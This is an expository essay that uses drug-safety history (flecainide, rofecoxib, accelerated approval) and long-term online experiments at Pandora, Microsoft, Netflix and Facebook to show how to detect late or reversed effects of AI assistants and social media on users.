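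After the 1989 results, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to use encainide and flecainide only for immediately life-threatening rhythms. Sales of drugs in this class fell by 75%. The book *Deadly Medicine* later alleged that such drugs had killed as many Americans as a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues looked for those deaths in national records in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997). Coronary deaths fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no increase when sales peaked. They concluded that an extra 6,000 or more deaths a year would have been visible.

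That argues against the book's larger estimates, but it doesn't show that the drugs were safe for patients like those in the trial. A smaller number of deaths could easily go unnoticed in a national rate that was already falling for other reasons. The effects of an AI assistant could go unnoticed in national exam results or productivity figures in the same way.

### Rofecoxib and a risk that took years to establish

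Encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate in a high-risk group, so ten months were enough to reveal the harm. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, caused a smaller number of heart attacks and strokes among people who were mostly at lower risk. When the FDA approved it in 1999, the safety data covered about 5,000 patients and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

The first warning came a year later from a trial in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Nobody could refute this from the trial alone, because it had no placebo group.

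The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial of whether it prevented growths in the bowel. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives the rates as 1.5 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. (One patient followed for a year, or four patients followed for three months each, make one patient-year.)

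These rates show why short trials could miss the risk. If researchers followed 2,500 people on each treatment for three months, or 625 patient-years per group, they would expect about nine events with rofecoxib and five with placebo. For rare events, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total number of events, or 3.8 here, so a gap of four or five could easily be chance. With 3,000 patient-years per group, they would expect 45 events with rofecoxib and 23 with placebo, a gap of about 2.6 times its standard error.

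Rofecoxib may have raised cardiovascular risk from the start of the bowel trial, with too few early events to reveal it. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths with rofecoxib and 34 with placebo, and the ratio between the groups didn't change much over time. That casts doubt on the common description of the harm as starting after 18 months, which is based on the two groups having similar rates until then. An evaluator who finds no difference in the first months therefore can't tell a delayed harm from one that the study was too small to detect.

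HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* describes an analysis that pooled the drug's placebo-controlled trials in the order their data arrived. By June 2001, more than three years before the drug was withdrawn, the pooled data showed a 35% higher risk of death or a cardiovascular event, at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had all worked as consultants for people suing the manufacturer, but they used the company's own randomised trials.

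Ordinary medical records might also have helped detect the harm sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) searched UK general practice records for 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared each person's use of the drug just before the event with their use in earlier periods. This method showed a clear association within two years of the drug's launch, whereas comparing these patients with similar users who had no such event took three years to show one.

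Over the whole period, the first method gives an 83% increase in risk and the second gives 18%. Part of the higher figure may come from growing use of a new drug, which makes people more likely to be taking it at any given time than a few months earlier, whether or not it harms them. The researchers also knew which harm to look for. Someone monitoring hundreds of possible harms in 2001 would have needed stronger evidence, because some associations would appear by chance.

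The usual system relies on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues explain why it works badly for this kind of harm. They estimate that it misses more than 90% of serious reactions, and it is especially weak for events that are common anyway. For example, a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. More than 80 million people took rofecoxib before its withdrawal. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, given to the US Senate, Graham estimated 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases in the United States.

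### Accelerated approval

Waiting for late outcomes also does harm, because some people die before an effective drug reaches them. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions with unmet medical needs. The company first shows an effect on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It can then sell the drug but must run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval into a regular one if the trial confirms the benefit, and can withdraw it if the trial does not.

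Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined what this policy did for older Americans. They followed 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. (One drug can have several uses, each with its own approval.) By late 2024, the FDA had converted 51 of them, 16 had left the market and 23 still awaited confirmation. About 178,700 people insured by Medicare, the US public programme for people over 65, received one of these drugs during the early-access period. Of these patients:

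- 45.3% took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit;
- 48.2% took one for a use with no survival benefit;
- 6.5% took one for a use whose effect on survival remained unknown.

Cutting across these groups, 17% of patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval.

Naci and colleagues then estimated that patients gained about 76,200 years of life in total, or roughly five months each, because they didn't have to wait for the confirmatory trial. On this evidence, a rule that made everyone wait would have shortened many patients' lives.

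But three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68.4% of those gains. Half of the 90 uses produced either no gain or a loss. Most patients received a drug without a proven survival benefit, and early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Both conclusions are correct because a policy can save many years of life through a few excellent drugs while most of the people it covers gain nothing measurable.

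The estimate of 76,200 years could be too high because it includes any numerical advantage in survival, even one that might be due to chance, and leaves out side effects. It could be too low because it counts missing survival data as no gain and includes nothing after 2022. An industry-sponsored study estimated 263,000 years for the whole United States, but it excluded 47% of eligible uses and relied partly on non-randomised trials.

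Faster confirmation would make early access better value for money. The breast cancer uses with no survival benefit took an average of 36.4 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 16.3 months for those with a benefit, so patients had more time to take the drugs that did not help them live longer. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the extra cost per year of life fell from about $263,000 to $179,000.

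In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how it would judge whether a trial is under way. Naci and colleagues cite evidence that drugs move to regular approval or are withdrawn sooner when the confirmatory trial is already under way at the time of accelerated approval.

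Starting a trial earlier won't help much if it measures the wrong thing. In *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022) looked at 38 drugs with accelerated approval. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial again used a surrogate as its main measure. A drug approved because it shrinks tumours might then get regular approval because it delays their growth, without anyone learning whether patients live longer. In the study by Naci and colleagues, only 25 of the 51 uses converted to regular approval had evidence of longer survival.

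Companies have little financial reason to find out whether a drug that improves an early measure also improves later outcomes. In Skydel and colleagues' study, public spending on a typical drug rose more than fivefold after it converted to full approval, and most of the money went to drugs whose benefit had been confirmed with surrogate measures. Naci and colleagues report that a drug's price doesn't tend to rise when a trial shows that it extends life.

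Regular approval can also rest on a surrogate, and the company then does not have to run a confirmatory trial. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) traced 392 cancer approvals of both kinds from 2006 to early 2023. Researchers later tested for an effect on survival in 147 of the approvals based on surrogates, and found one in only 38. Some of the other drugs may relieve symptoms, or extend life by too little for their trials to detect, but success on the surrogate was weak evidence of longer life.

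### How far the comparison with AI holds

An evaluator could copy the heart trial's design almost directly. All participants would use an AI assistant for a month, and the evaluator would keep only those whose work improved. A random half of them would then lose the assistant for a year, after which both halves would do the same tasks without it. This would show whether continued use harms people whose early results were good. It would miss any lasting damage from the first month, because both halves would have suffered it. Detecting that damage would require a control group that went without the assistant from the first day, as the moricizine trial had.

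The results of such a trial would be harder to interpret for AI than for a drug. A flecainide tablet had the same composition in 1989 as in 1986, so a result from the trial applied to the tablets in every pharmacy. Developers may replace an AI model within months. The drugs that Skydel and colleagues studied took a median of 28 months to go from accelerated to regular approval, and a confirmatory trial of that length could end after most users had moved on to another model. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by testing a design choice that lasts across versions, such as whether a tutor gives hints before answers. They would still need to check from time to time that the choice has a similar effect with newer models.

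The FDA approves a drug for a specific use in a defined group of patients. A general AI assistant may help a lawyer draft a contract and help a pupil finish algebra homework without learning the algebra, so no single trial can establish that it is safe. Evaluators would have to choose the uses where a late harm would matter most and test each one separately. Even in medicine, people apply results to patients unlike those studied. Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people with harmless premature heartbeats, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that cardiologists later made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's evidence of harm to kinds of heart disease that were not included in the trial.

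Deaths are also easy to count because hospitals record them whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so researchers could look for rofecoxib's effects years later. But nobody routinely records how well an accountant works without an AI assistant. If that skill declines, the accountant may not notice, and anyone who later suspects a decline may have no old records to check. Before release, AI evaluators therefore have to decide which late outcomes to measure, and they have to test people at the start to have a baseline.

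Feedback is another difference between drugs and AI systems. Giving one patient a heart drug doesn't change how it works in the next, so randomising individuals measures nearly all of its effect. (Antibiotics are an exception, because their use breeds resistant bacteria.) The same design can miss much of an AI system's effect, because the system changes surroundings that both groups share.

Accelerated approval depends on a regulator that can require a trial and act on the result. Monitoring duties for AI rarely include a randomised test of a late outcome. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers faster than a drug company can withdraw a drug from pharmacies, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and switching one off doesn't restore a skill that users have lost. However, AI companies can randomly assign millions of users to different versions of a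 product and record much of what those users do at very little extra cost, which gives them a large advantage over drug makers.

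## Running experiments for months on online platforms

Online platforms routinely randomise millions of users, and a few have kept the experimental groups separate for more than a year. Sigerson and colleagues collected what people at 15 platforms and four universities know about early and late effects. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users typically runs 10,000 to 100,000 experiments a year, or more, and most last between three days and three months. Companies care about results over a quarter or a year, but they can't wait that long before every decision. They usually measure an early effect and assume it will last, which a long experiment can check directly.

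### Choosing the groups and keeping them apart

A company can release a change to everyone except a small random holdout, or it can give the change only to a small random group. Pandora, a US internet radio service, did the second. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora varied the number of ads for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got different combinations of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% of listeners formed a control group. The experiment covered almost 35 million people.

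Pandora's software assigned each listener to a group using a number computed from the listener's ID and a random seed unique to the experiment. The same ID always gave the same number, so listeners stayed in their groups without anyone keeping a list, and the software assigned new listeners the same way. Keeping groups stable for months matters because a short test includes mostly heavy users. Someone who opens an app every two months is unlikely to appear in a one-week test, and may react differently from someone who opens it daily.

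The new seed also protected the experiment from the effects of earlier ones. Platforms often use the same groups of users for one test after another. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that two groups at Microsoft still differed for about three weeks after a 47-day experiment ended. In another case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and that group's behaviour hadn't fully recovered three months later. A new experiment on those groups would have started with a difference it didn't cause. Reshuffling the users prevents this, and comparing the new groups before the experiment starts shows whether the shuffle worked. Goli and colleagues compared listening, ads heard and paid subscriptions in the month before Pandora's experiment and found no more difference between the groups than chance would produce.

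A user's ID has to last as long as the experiment. Many websites recognise visitors by a cookie, a small file in the browser that people can delete. Suppose 40% of users delete theirs during an experiment with two equal groups, and the website treats them as new visitors. Half of them will be assigned to the other group, so a fifth of each original group will now be getting the other group's version. If users are affected only by the version they currently get, the measured gap shrinks to 60% of the true one. Microsoft therefore advises using cookies only for short experiments.

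The size of a holdout depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If half of users visit on a given day, comparing a holdout of 100,000 people with many millions of other users measures the difference in that share with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many people, who all miss a change that may benefit them. Running the experiment longer is not always a substitute for enlarging the holdout. Kohavi and colleagues found that for visits per user, the uncertainty in the percentage effect hardly shrank over a month, because differences between users grew as fast as the data accumulated.

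Keeping the treatment fixed is harder than assigning it. Pandora planned for its heaviest group to hear four times as many ads as its lightest, but advertisers didn't buy every slot, and the experiment changed only the mobile app. The heaviest group actually heard 5.0 ads an hour and the lightest 2.7. Goli and colleagues allowed for this by relating each group's listening to the average number of ads the group heard. They used group averages because differences between them come from the random assignment, whereas the number of ads each person hears depends partly on how that person listens.

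### Counting the people who leave

Over many months, some people stop using a product, and the treatment may affect who stops. Suppose the treated and control groups each start with 500 heavy users, who spend ten hours a week on a service, and 500 light users, who spend two. Nobody leaves the control group. In the treated group, 300 light users leave, and everyone else keeps spending the same amount of time on it.

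| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| People remaining | 1,000 | 700 |
| Total hours a week | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Hours per remaining person | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Hours per person assigned | 6.0 | 5.4 |

An analyst who looks only at remaining users would report a 29% gain from a change that cut total use by 10%. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists this survivorship bias among the main dangers of long tests. The remedy is to divide total hours by the number of users originally assigned, counting zero hours for those who left.

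Goli and colleagues did this, and it made a large difference. Only about 14 million of the 34 million listeners in their analysis were still active in the final month. Each extra ad per hour reduced total listening by 2.1%. Roughly 40% of that decline came from people who had stopped listening altogether, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and only 18% from people who listened for less time on the days they tuned in.

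When a person stops using an AI assistant, their later hours of use can be recorded as zero, but an outcome such as unaided skill can't, because they still have some skill. The evaluator has to find and test them. If that fails, the evaluator can at least calculate how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users take a test and 495 pass. The pass rate for all 1,000 would be 49.5% if every missing user would have failed and 59.5% if every one would have passed. A gap between two assistants that is smaller than this 10-point range could be due entirely to which users left.

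### Separating novelty from lasting change

People click on a new button because it is new, but experienced users can be slower at first because a menu has moved. Sigerson and colleagues report that novelty effects are common, though the workshop experts disagreed about how often these effects change a decision. In one Pinterest experiment with badges, the increase in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5% but stayed positive.

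Such trends can also appear convincingly by chance. Feature owners often watch the average effect so far, which swings widely in the first days and then settles. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that when a change has no effect, the first day's result still has a 67% chance of falling outside the range of results expected after three weeks. They show a graph from a test in which both groups had the same version, but the results look like those of a feature that starts badly and improves each day as users get used to it.

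Evaluators have several ways to find real changes in users:

- **Look only at new users.** They have no habits from the old version, so neither novelty nor relearning affects them. They may differ from established users in other ways, though.
- **Compare the gap early and late.** *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft method based on difference-in-differences. The analyst subtracts the early gap between treatment and control from the later gap. Holidays and news events cancel out if they affect both groups equally. At Pinterest, the change would be 2.5 − 7 = −4.5 points.
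- **Give both groups the same version at the end.** Any gap that remains must come from a lasting change in the users, since what they now see is identical.

Google has used the last method for search ads, but Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) explains that it gives an answer only after a treatment period of several months. To get estimates sooner, Google adds a second treated group, which it redraws at random every day. People in this group see the same version that day as people in the long-running treated group, but most of them have little previous experience of it. The difference between the two groups that day therefore estimates the effect of long exposure, and Google can track this estimate while the experiment is running.

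### How much of an effect a short test sees

The workshop experts reported that when a social media platform changes its ranking of posts, the effect on daily active users (the people who visit on a given day) takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size along a smooth exponential curve, the share of it present on day t is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, the formula gives the middle column below. Many tests report an average over all days so far, which is lower still because it includes the first days, when the effect was close to zero.

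| Day | Share of the final effect on that day | Average share up to that day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 8% |
| 14 | 28% | 15% |
| 30 | 50% | 28% |
| 90 | 88% | 58% |
| 180 | 98% | 76% |

An evaluator who knew the half-life could multiply the day-7 effect by 6.7 to get the final effect. That would also multiply the standard error by 6.7, so the evaluator could detect only quite large effects from a week's data.

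Pandora's effect grew even more slowly. At first a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction was 0.07%. The effect kept growing for a year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have found about a third of the final effect, which implies a half-life of roughly 50 to 100 days if the same curve applies. The right length for a test also depends on the outcome being measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

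### Why Pandora's ordinary records gave wrong answers

Pandora already had records of how many ads people heard and how much they listened. Goli and colleagues used the records of the 18 million people in the control group to test whether careful analysis could have replaced the 21 months of waiting. The table shows each method's estimate of how one extra ad per hour affects total listening.

| Method | Estimated change in listening |
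|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison using differences in advertisers' demand across places and age groups | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available for them and then hear fewer per hour. Heavy listening lowers the ad rate, but in the records it looks as though the low ad rate causes people to listen more. An analyst without the experiment might well have trusted the largest estimate, because it came from the most elaborate method.

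In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners who paid for the ad-free version by 0.14 percentage points. The records wrongly suggested that more ads would lower that share, perhaps because annoyed listeners never formed the habit of listening.

### How often the early direction is wrong

Most of the workshop experts didn't consider reversals, where an early gain becomes a late loss or vice versa, a common problem. They thought published accounts exaggerate them because a reversal makes a better story. Kohavi and colleagues searched Microsoft's experiments and found no statistically significant effect that had later become significant in the opposite direction because of novelty or relearning. Significant effects more often grew in their original direction.

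In the largest published comparison, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked two-week forecasts against two-month results for 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation software. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, and no forecast would have led Netflix to launch a version that was clearly harmful at two months.

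Agreement was easy partly because few of the changes had a clear effect. The two-month result was also an average over all 63 days, including the 14 days used for the forecast. If a change raised viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.25% for the next seven weeks, its 63-day average would be (14 × 1 − 49 × 0.25)/63, or about +0.03%, so the reversal would not show up as a negative result.

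Zhang and colleagues also make a good argument for short tests. Since the two-week forecast missed about a third of the clearly beneficial changes, a company would need about 1.5 times as many tests to find the same number of improvements. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks frees more than enough capacity for that, if the company has more ideas of the same quality. Testing every small adjustment to a recommendation system for two months would probably do more harm than good.

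### Cases in which the direction changed

The known exceptions mostly involve a few kinds of change. The workshop experts named content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases that involve content quality.

Facebook randomly chose some users and switched off many of the rules that lower the ranking of poor content in their feeds. The rules against clickbait and sites built mainly to show ads mattered most. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active on most other measures. After two years, they were less active overall than other users. YouTube did the opposite, lowering the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but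 by three months it had recovered and was above that of a holdout group.

Facebook saw a similar recovery when it sent people only a few notifications. Use of the site fell at first, but the company kept the experiment going for a year because its analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually return more often. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reports that use gradually rose again and ended higher than with the usual number of notifications.

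In the best documented case, Microsoft deliberately made its search engine worse for a random group of users, giving them results from an older ranking system for 47 days in early 2011. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) analysed data from 2.2 million people. Visits per user rose for the first three days and then fell, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Other measures showed the problem from the first day, when people needed about 2% more searches per visit and fewer of their searches succeeded.

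Song and colleagues also followed about 5,000 people in each group who, after the third week, made a search that the old system handled especially badly. Before then, the two groups behaved alike. Afterwards, the treated people visited 5% less often within days and 20% less often at the worst point. The share of their searches that looked for a known website also rose, from around 40% to as much as 64%, which suggests that they were taking harder questions elsewhere.

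Judging a search engine by searches or revenue alone can lead to the wrong conclusion, because both can rise when its results get worse. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave Bing users very poor results and raised searches per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on ads because the ordinary results were useless.

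In each of these cases, the change seems to have had a fast effect and a slow one in opposite directions. A notification brings someone back within minutes, but the annoyance builds up over months. In an invented example, removing clickbait cuts watch time by 1% immediately, while growing trust eventually adds 1.3%, with a half-life of 30 days. The total effect is −0.5% after three weeks, zero after about nine weeks, +0.1% after three months and eventually +0.3%. A single effect that grows smoothly can't change sign, however slow it is. An evaluator can therefore reserve long experiments for changes whose early gain might come from something that is bad for the user, such as making a chatbot more flattering.

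### Why the records may miss reversals

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Long experiments are expensive, so companies keep them for their most important changes. Huang and colleagues found that WeChat's search team had run only two long experiments on single changes during the period they studied. In one of them, the benefit rose sharply for two weeks and then settled slightly lower, so the early estimate was somewhat too high but correctly showed a benefit.

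Companies also miss some reversals because they stop losing tests early. Kohavi and colleagues advise against extending an experiment that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This protects users from bad changes, but a company that follows the advice will hardly ever see an early loss become a gain. If YouTube had stopped its test when watch time was down 0.5%, it would have recorded a failed idea and missed the reversal. Microsoft's failure to find any reversals is therefore stronger evidence about early gains than about early losses. Even for gains, Microsoft counted only effects that were significant in both directions, which would have excluded the Bing experiment because its early rise in visits was not significant.

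The published exceptions are also a biased sample, because companies choose which successes to describe. The YouTube figures come from an executive's account in a book, and some of the Facebook figures come from leaked documents. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of reversals from either kind of evidence.

Experiments are also limited by how long they run. Netflix's "long-term" result came after two months, whereas Facebook's loss was reported after two years. A platform could run thousands of two-month tests without finding a harm that takes a year to appear.

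Nearly all of these experiments also measure retention and revenue. A steady rise in daily use may be good for a company whether or not it is good for users' mental health or their ability to do things unaided. The finding that reversals are rare applies to retention and revenue, and evaluators have no basis for extending it to outcomes that platforms didn't measure. The experiments also randomised individuals and looked mainly at their own behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues point out that long comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on content creators or viewers' friends.

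### When a chatbot's model changes during the experiment

A company might want to know whether a chatbot that gives hints leaves people more capable after six months than one that gives direct answers. If the company replaces the underlying model after three months, the experiment no longer tests a single treatment. Sigerson and colleagues describe the result as the effect of a sequence of treatments, and list separating the effects of the individual treatments as an open problem.

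The company could freeze the old model for everyone in the experiment. That keeps the treatment fixed, but people may leave because competitors now offer something better, and the experiment will measure a model that nobody else uses. If the company freezes only the holdout, the gap between the groups will include everything the company has changed since. In 2016, Twitter began keeping some users on a feed in date order. Researchers reported in 2022 that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day, but they were comparing the old feed with a ranking system that the company had been free to change for six years.

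A better design randomly splits each group again on the day the model is replaced. Half of the people who had hints keep getting them from the new model, and the other half switch to direct answers. The company splits the direct-answer group in the same way. The table gives invented results for unaided success after six months.

| Old model, months 1–3 | New model, months 4–6 | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
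| Direct answers | Direct answers | 50% |
| Direct answers | Hints | 56% |
| Hints | Direct answers | 54% |
| Hints | Hints | 62% |

Without the second draw, the company would have only the first and last rows, which differ by 12 points, and could not tell how much of that gap came from a model that no longer exists. All four rows together show that hints on the new model add 6 points for people who previously had direct answers and 8 for people who already had hints. They also show that three months of hints on the old model still make a 4-point difference among people who have since switched to direct answers.

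Each further replacement doubles the number of sequences, so three replacements would require 16 groups. A company that can't fill that many groups could instead move everyone to the same version of the new model on the same day. That ends the original comparison, but the gap that remains between the groups measures the lasting effect of the old model, as in Google's method for ads.

Random assignment can't keep the groups fully separate if the company trains its next model on conversations from both. People who got direct answers would then be using a model trained partly on the conversations of people who got hints. Training a separate model for each group avoids this mixing, but each model then learns from a smaller and different set of conversations than it would after a full release.

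## Measuring the social media harms that engagement figures left out

A platform's retention and revenue can improve for years while its users become worse off. The platform's logs contain no data on loneliness or depression, so analyzing the logs alone can't measure a change in either.

Averages also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a new feature makes 5% of users so unhappy that they cut their use by 20%, while the other 95% use the product 2% more. Total use rises by 0.9%, so the company keeps the feature.

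People may also keep using a product only because everyone else does. A teenager might open Instagram every day because friends arrange to meet there, yet be happier if nobody at school had it. If a company switches the app off for a thousand scattered users, the experiment measures only how those users fare while their friends stay on it.

### Asking users whether they want what the feed shows

In early 2023, Twitter ranked posts largely by how likely each user was to reply, share or click. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users wanted the posts that this ranking put first (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 recruited users, they collected about ten posts from the top of the ranked feed and about ten that the user would have seen in a feed sorted by date. Each user then rated both sets.

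Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the date-ordered feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the ranked political posts and 38% of the date-ordered ones. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer these posts to the date-ordered ones. They slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall, so the ranking matched their preferences better outside politics.

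Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by users' own ratings of what they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers by removing posts from the other side.

This kind of study takes only minutes of each user's time and could be run before a ranking system is released. But it measures reactions to single posts, so it can't show whether reading angry posts for months makes users unhappier.

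### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that measured wellbeing directly, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. All of them had agreed to deactivate their account for payment. The researchers randomly assigned some to stay off for all six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Because both groups had agreed to deactivate, the comparison isn't between people who were willing to leave and people who weren't.

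Six weeks without Facebook improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the control group. Six weeks without Instagram improved them by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

That is a small effect if everyone shares it equally, but the average would also be 0.06 if a tenth of users improved by 0.6 standard deviations and nobody else changed. An evaluator needs about 2,200 people in each group to have an even chance of detecting the average effect. If the evaluator knew who the affected tenth were, 22 of them in each group would be enough.

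Looking for affected subgroups after an experiment is risky because an analyst who checks 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" when none exists. Allcott and colleagues report that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect, but they call this analysis exploratory. The result for young women is a good reason to run a new experiment with that subgroup specified in advance.

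Participants also knew they had left and may have expected to feel better. Their friends stayed, so any benefit of leaving came with a loss of contact that would not occur if everyone left together.

### When a whole college joins at once

Facebook's early history lets researchers study what happens when nearly everyone joins. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook reached each college with a national health survey that many colleges already ran.

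They used difference-in-differences, the method that Microsoft uses to separate novelty from lasting change. Suppose the share of students reporting depression rises from 20% to 24% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 20% to 22% over the same period at a college that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, which is 2 percentage points.

Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The effect was larger among students who had been exposed for longer and among those likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as students living off campus.

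The survey didn't ask who had an account, so the estimate covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined. A deactivation experiment doesn't measure any harm to those students.

The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed equally at colleges that got the site early and those that got it late. That is debatable because Facebook reached selective colleges first. Braghieri and colleagues found similar trends before the site arrived, which supports the assumption, but the trends could still have diverged later for other reasons. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, still singles the study out for its design, in a field where much of the evidence comes from surveys with "hopeless confounding".

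The site was also very different then. It had no phone app, and its News Feed began only in September 2006. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm a student body, but its figure shouldn't be applied to TikTok.

### Preferring that a product did not exist

Economists often measure what a product is worth to people by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, suspected that this overstates the value of social media, since part of the payment compensates people for being left out. They put two kinds of choice to US college students:

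1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while others keep theirs?
2. How much would you need to be paid, or be willing to pay, for other students and you to deactivate together?

Some of the choices could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly. According to Bursztyn's registration of the studies (2025), other participants answered the same questions about navigation apps, whose value depends much less on whether friends use them.

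In the 2023 working paper, users wanted an average of $47 to leave Instagram alone and $59 to leave TikTok alone. They would have paid $10 and $28 for everyone to leave together. Setting a world without the app at zero, these averages imply roughly the following values:

| Situation | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including you | −$10 | −$28 |
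| Everyone uses it except you | −$57 | −$87 |

A user in the second row has a good reason to stay, because quitting alone would cost them another $47 or $59. Daily use shows that the second row is better than the third, but not how either compares with the first. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter summary of the research, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users feel worse off because of the platform.

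The students were predicting how they would feel in a situation that few of them had experienced, and they may be wrong. Braghieri and colleagues avoided that problem by observing an entire student body, but they could study only a network that arrived in stages, whereas Bursztyn and colleagues' method works for a product that everybody already has.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics working with Meta tested whether ranked feeds make users' politics more extreme, as many people expected. For three months around the 2020 US election, they changed what consenting users saw.

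In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a feed in date order. The experiment included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the date-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while uncivil posts in their Facebook feeds fell by nearly half. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge.

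Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They cut the share of posts that treated users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight measures of political attitudes they had chosen in advance changed detectably. In the deactivation experiments, six weeks away from Facebook or Instagram also had an effect close to zero on polarisation.

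Together, these results are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months hardly changes that person's politics. They also show the risk of assuming the worst from an early measure, because an evaluator who saw the large changes in time spent and content seen could easily have forecast a political effect that did not appear.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise one serious objection to a broader reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They point out that Meta introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, so the control group's feed contained less misinformation than usual.

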